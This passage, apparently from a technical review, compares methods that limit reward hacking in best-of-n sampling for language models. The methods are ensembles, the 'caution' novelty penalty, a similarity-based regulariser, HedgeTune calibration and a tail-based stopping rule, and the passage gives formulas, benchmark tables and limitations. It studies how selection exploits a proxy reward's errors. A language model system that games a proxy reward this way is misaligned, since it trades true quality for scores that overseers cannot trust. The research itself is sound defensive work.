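Shared errors are a likely reason, because averaging can't remove them. If each member's error has variance v and any two members' errors have correlation c, the error of the average of k members has variance

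v [c + (1 − c)/k]

In the earlier model with independent normal errors, where the true reward and the error both have variance 1, best-of-64 with one reward model increases the expected true reward by 1.66. Averaging five reward models whose errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5 raises this gain to 1.85, and adding more such models cannot raise it above 1.91. If the errors were uncorrelated, five models would give a gain of 2.14.

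Systematic errors are a worse problem for an ensemble because all its members share them. If labellers liked fluent summaries with invented details, every member trained on their choices will overrate output D in the four-output example. Because all the members score D too highly, neither taking the lowest score nor penalising the spread lowers D's rank. An ensemble of k members also takes about k times as much computation to train and run as a single model. Yu and colleagues consider this impractical for organisations that train only one reward model per domain.

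### Penalising unfamiliar responses

Yu and colleagues keep a single reward model and subtract a penalty from its score. Their method, caution, reverses an idea from reinforcement learning called curiosity, in which an agent earns a bonus for reaching situations that it predicts badly. Caution treats a bad prediction as a sign that the reward may be unreliable. It ranks responses by

r̂(x, y) − w ‖P(x, y) − T(x, y)‖²

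Here T is the reward model's internal representation of the text after its first 10 layers, P is a lighter network that learns to predict T, and w is the strength of the penalty. P trains on up to 5,000 of the base model's answers to questions from GSM8K, Cobbe and colleagues' collection of school mathematics problems. This training needs no correctness labels. Afterward, P should predict T well for ordinary answers and badly for unusual ones.

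In the experiments, Yu and colleagues put both terms on the same scale and varied w from 0 (reward only) to 1 (penalty only), so the score they used must have been a weighted average. Their main results match the run with w = 0.8, in which the penalty counts four times as much as the reward. The table gives the highest accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512:

| Benchmark | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both |
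|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 81.3%, 80.3% | 82.6%, 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 12.3%, 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 22.9%, 22.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

On GSM8K, the penalty prevents most of the decline and raises accuracy by 9.6 percentage points at n = 512. The paper's headline gain of 15.5% is relative and compares caution's best result with the reward model's result at n = 512. The reward model alone fails almost completely on BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks outside mathematics.

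Selecting answers by the penalty alone works best on both of the harder benchmarks, although the penalty does not estimate quality. P was trained on both right and wrong answers, so a low penalty means only that an answer resembles what the base model usually writes for school mathematics problems. Pessimism is meant to discount the reward only where it is unreliable, but on BigBench-Hard, ignoring the reward entirely worked best. Giving the reward even a fifth of the weight halved the accuracy at n = 512.

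The penalty improved on a single random draw as well as preventing damage. The reward model's best result on BigBench-Hard at any n was 17.3%, and every method returns the same random draw at n = 1, so a single draw can't have scored much above that. The penalty alone scored about 5 points above 17.3%.

Some of this gain may come from formatting. Yu and colleagues say that many GSM8K responses contain the right answer but don't present it in the required form, and that the penalty filters those out. In one example, the reward model ranked a wrong and misformatted answer first among 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. In another, a correct and properly formatted answer rose from 976th to first. A simple rule could discard misformatted answers before the reward model ranks the rest. None of the listed baselines does this, so it is unclear how much of the improvement requires a learned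 penalty.

Their theory doesn't explain the penalty's success either. It represents each response as a vector of normally distributed features. The true reward depends on some of the features, and the reward model's errors depend on the others, whose size the penalty measures. If the two groups are uncorrelated, choosing the response with the lowest penalty does no better on average than a single draw. The errors are then also normal and independent of the true reward, so ordinary best-of-n keeps improving with n. Best-of-n obtains a constant share of the best possible gain, 71% if the reward and the error have equal variance. Caution's share approaches 100%, but this advantage is different from preventing a decline.

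Accuracy at n = 512 and w = 0.8 was 81.0% when P predicted the reward model's features and 74.9% when it predicted the output of a random network. The predictors with the lowest training error, 0.127, gave lower accuracy (78.4% and 80.2%) than lighter predictors with errors of 0.242 to 0.281 (81.3% to 82.2%). Yu and colleagues think that a very good predictor also reproduces the features of unusual answers, so its error no longer flags them. A designer therefore needs some labelled answers to choose P, rather than relying on its training error. Choosing w also requires labelled answers, since a weight of 0.2 raised accuracy at n = 512 by only about 1 point.

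Scoring a response takes one extra pass through P, which uses about as much compute as the reward model. Because caution lowers the scores of unusual answers instead of rejecting them outright, it can still accept an unusual but good answer if the reward is high enough. It is likely to miss a false statement in an ordinary-looking answer, such as a wrong name in a fluent summary, because the error may barely change the features. The experiments used one base model with 3 billion parameters, mainly one small reward model, and tasks with checkable answers, so they provide little evidence about open-ended writing or much stronger models.

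### Staying close to the other samples

A system can also detect an unusual response by comparing it with the rest of the batch. Minimum Bayes risk decoding returns the sample with the highest average similarity to all the samples. Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2025), in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, add this average to the reward and select the response with the highest

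r̂(x, y) + β × (1/n) Σ_j U(y, y_j)

U measures the similarity between two responses, here using the cosine similarity of their sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. With β = 0 the method is ordinary best-of-n, and with a very large β the reward no longer affects the selection.

In the four-output example, suppose the two correct summaries, A and B, have a similarity of 0.8 to each other. The off-topic C has a similarity of 0.1 to every other output, and D, because of its false details, has a similarity of 0.5 to A and B. In a large batch, the average similarity is about 0.85 for A, 0.79 for B and 0.47 for D. B, the best output, wins when β is between about 3.1 and 16.7. D wins below that range, and A wins above it.

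However, a few false details may barely change a summary's embedding. If D is as similar to A and B as they are to each other, its average similarity rises to 0.74 and the method never selects B, whatever the value of β. Its choice changes directly from D, the false summary, to A, the bland one, at a β of about 17.

Adding log-probability to the reward would also favor typical responses. It is equivalent to penalizing KL divergence from the base model, because a rule that always returns y has a divergence of −log π_ref(y | x). But log-probability treats each wording as a separate outcome. If the base model can phrase the same correct summary in a hundred ways, each wording has a low probability even though the meaning is common. The similarity term raises each wording's score because the other ninety-nine are similar to it.

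Jinnai and colleagues report that adding a KL term didn't improve on best-of-n in most cases. For one prompt, the KL values ranged from 627 to 5,870 across 128 responses, so the term would outweigh most rewards unless its weight was tiny. If weighted heavily enough to override the reward, a log-probability term selects the most probable sample, and the similarity term selects the one most similar to the others. A strong KL penalty on the whole distribution of outputs would reproduce the base model's variety, but neither of these terms does.

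Jinnai and colleagues tested the method on general instructions and on dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness, using base models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The three proxy reward models had rank correlations of only 0.32 to 0.40 with the gold reward model. With up to 128 samples, the combined score earned a higher gold reward than best-of-n or minimum Bayes risk decoding in most settings. This is decent evidence that the method works with weak reward models, but it doesn't establish the same for strong ones. The final evaluation also used a reward model, and they acknowledge that human evaluation would be desirable.

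Choosing β for this method requires true-reward scores, and the best value varies a lot. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the best values found were between 0.05 and 2 with two of the proxies. With the third, the best value found was 20 on all three datasets, the largest value tried, so the actual best may be higher. But Jinnai and colleagues found that scores for as few as 10 prompts were enough to choose a β that beat best-of-n.

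They list computing time as a major limitation because the number of comparisons grows with the square of n, and Yu and colleagues make the same objection. This objection applies to similarity measures that must process each pair of texts separately, but not to cosine similarity. If every embedding has length 1, a response's average cosine similarity is the dot product of its embedding with the average embedding. The system can compute the average embedding once, so the work grows only in proportion to n.

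### Tuning the selection strength with true-reward scores

HedgeTune, which Khalaf and colleagues introduced, searches for the best n in best-of-n, λ in soft best-of-n, or μ in Best-of-Poisson without changing the reward model. It needs a set of responses with both proxy and true rewards. The true rewards can come from a stronger reward model or a language model judge that would take too much compute to run on every response.

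The method first replaces each proxy score with its quantile u. For best-of-n, it then looks for a value of n at which a small increase would leave the expected true reward unchanged. With g(u) as the true reward at quantile u, differentiating the density n u^(n−1) with respect to n gives the condition

∫₀¹ g(u) (1 + n log u) u^(n−1) du = 0

HedgeTune replaces the integral with a sum over the labelled responses, solves for n numerically and rounds the result. For soft best-of-n, a larger λ shifts probability towards higher quantiles within each batch. This helps as long as the true reward and the quantile have a positive average covariance among the selected outputs, so HedgeTune solves for the λ at which that covariance reaches zero.

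In Khalaf and colleagues' simplest test, g(u) is proportional to u¹²(1 − u), which is highest at the 92nd percentile and falls to zero at the top. The expected true reward under best-of-n is then proportional to n/[(n + 12)(n + 13)], which peaks at n = √156, or about 12.5. If we scale g so that its highest value is 1, the expected true reward is 0.19 for a single draw, 0.68 for best-of-12 and 0.32 for best-of-80. HedgeTune found the right setting for best-of-n and Best-of-Poisson. Khalaf and colleagues report that the calculation is much harder for soft best-of-n and can be numerically unstable.

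A second test used 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post. Khalaf and colleagues treated a reward model's scores as the true reward and made a proxy that reversed the order of the highest scores. They measured the chance that the selected summary's true reward exceeded a random summary's by at least 10%. When the reversal affected only the top 5%, soft best-of-n with the best λ beat ordinary best-of-n on this measure by about 10% once n reached about 50. Since the researchers built the reward hacking into the proxy, the test shows that tuning can work but not how often a real system needs it. The comparison also favors the tuned method, because someone with the same labels could have chosen a smaller n for best-of-n.

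The more realistic test used reward models with 44 million parameters, trained on between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons labelled by a larger gold reward model. A 1.4-billion-parameter base model generated 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. Where reward hacking occurred, the right n, λ or μ avoided the decline in true reward. Where selecting by the proxy lowered the true reward from the start, the best choice was λ = 0, which returns a random sample. These findings are nearly guaranteed when the true reward is available for choosing the setting. Whether a setting chosen on some prompts works on others matters more. Reward models this small are also a poor guide to how sharply the true reward would peak with current ones.

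HedgeTune can also stop at the wrong point, because its condition holds at every peak and trough of the expected true reward, and there can be more than one of each. A safer method is to use the same labelled scores to compute the expected true reward at every candidate n, then choose the n with the highest value. This takes almost no extra computation and doesn't assume a single peak.

Both approaches need labels for responses with high proxy scores. Best-of-100 returns a response from the top 1% of proxy scores 63% of the time. If a designer labels 1,000 random responses to a prompt, only about 10 of them are in that top 1%, so those 10 largely determine the estimate. Including more top-scoring responses among the 1,000 would give a better estimate for the same effort. Once the designer has chosen the setting, HedgeTune adds no computation to selection, and using a smaller n reduces it.

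### Stopping without labels

Yano and colleagues propose a stopping rule that uses only the reward scores for the current prompt. After each new sample, the rule fits a mixture of two normal distributions to the scores so far. Yano and colleagues assume that the group with the higher mean contains the correct answers and the other group the wrong ones. If the lower group has the larger spread, the rule estimates the crossover scale n* by putting the fitted means and standard deviations into its formula. Sampling stops once the number of samples reaches this estimate, and the system returns the highest-scoring response so far. The rule never stops before 32 samples, because its approximation to the highest score is too inaccurate for smaller batches.

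Yano and colleagues tested the rule with RAMO, the 8-billion-parameter reward model with which reward hacking was especially common. On problems where hacking occurred, the rule was more accurate than ordinary best-of-n and used far fewer samples. On problems where accuracy kept rising with n, it did not improve accuracy. The benefit therefore depends on how common hacking is. With the four reward models whose average accuracy was still rising at n = 8,192, stopping early offers less benefit and risks losing more accuracy.

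The estimate of n* is also very noisy for small batches, because n* is so sensitive to the spread gap. If the standard deviations are 1 and 1.4 and 32 scores are split evenly between the groups, the estimated gap has a standard error of about 0.3, compared with a true gap of 0.4, even if the system knows which answers are correct. Since the rule checks its condition after every sample and stops as soon as it holds, a single low estimate of n* is enough to end sampling too early.

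The two groups may reflect short and long answers, or two common ways of solving the problem, rather than correct and wrong answers. Yano and colleagues say that reversed groups are rare because current reward models usually give correct answers higher scores, and they add a safeguard against reversal. They acknowledge that the rule needs more study when wrong answers score higher on average or when the scores don't form two roughly normal groups. Wrong answers' scores also often have a long lower tail, which can trigger the rule needlessly.

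### Labels, computation and mostly wrong samples

The table compares what each method needs beyond an existing reward model and what is likely to happen when the base model gets nearly every sample wrong.

| Method | Labels | Added computation | When nearly all samples are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | None for a plain average | Training and running several reward models | Can find a rare correct answer unless the members share an error |
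| Caution | Some correct answers to choose w and P | One extra network per response | Favors typical answers, which are usually wrong |
| Minimum-Bayes-risk term | True-reward scores, perhaps for as few as 10 prompts | An embedding per response and a similarity calculation | Favors the largest group of similar answers, which is usually wrong |
| HedgeTune | True-reward scores for many responses | A single calibration | Recommends a large n only if the reward model ranks rare correct answers first |
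| Tail-based stopping | None | Repeated curve fitting, offset by fewer samples | May stop before a correct answer appears |

Penalties on unusual responses do the most harm when correct answers are rare. Suppose 5% of the answers are correct, wrong answers have an average similarity of 0.9 to one another and 0.8 to correct ones, and correct answers have an average similarity of 0.95 to one another. A wrong answer's average similarity to the batch is then about 0.09 higher than a correct one's. With a penalty weight of β = 20, a correct answer needs a reward lead of 1.75 points to be selected. Stopping sampling early makes it more likely that the batch contains no correct answer. If 1% of samples are correct, a batch of 32 contains a correct answer 28% of the time, compared with 99% for a batch of 512.

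The penalty alone did best on BigBench-Hard even though most answers there were wrong. This may be because an average accuracy below 20% can combine problems that the base model usually solves, where favoring typical answers helps, with problems that it almost never solves, where favoring them hurts. The hard problems also need a reward model that can recognise a rare correct answer, and the one in that experiment apparently could not. With a better reward model, a heavy penalty could discard the rare correct answers that make a large batch worth drawing.
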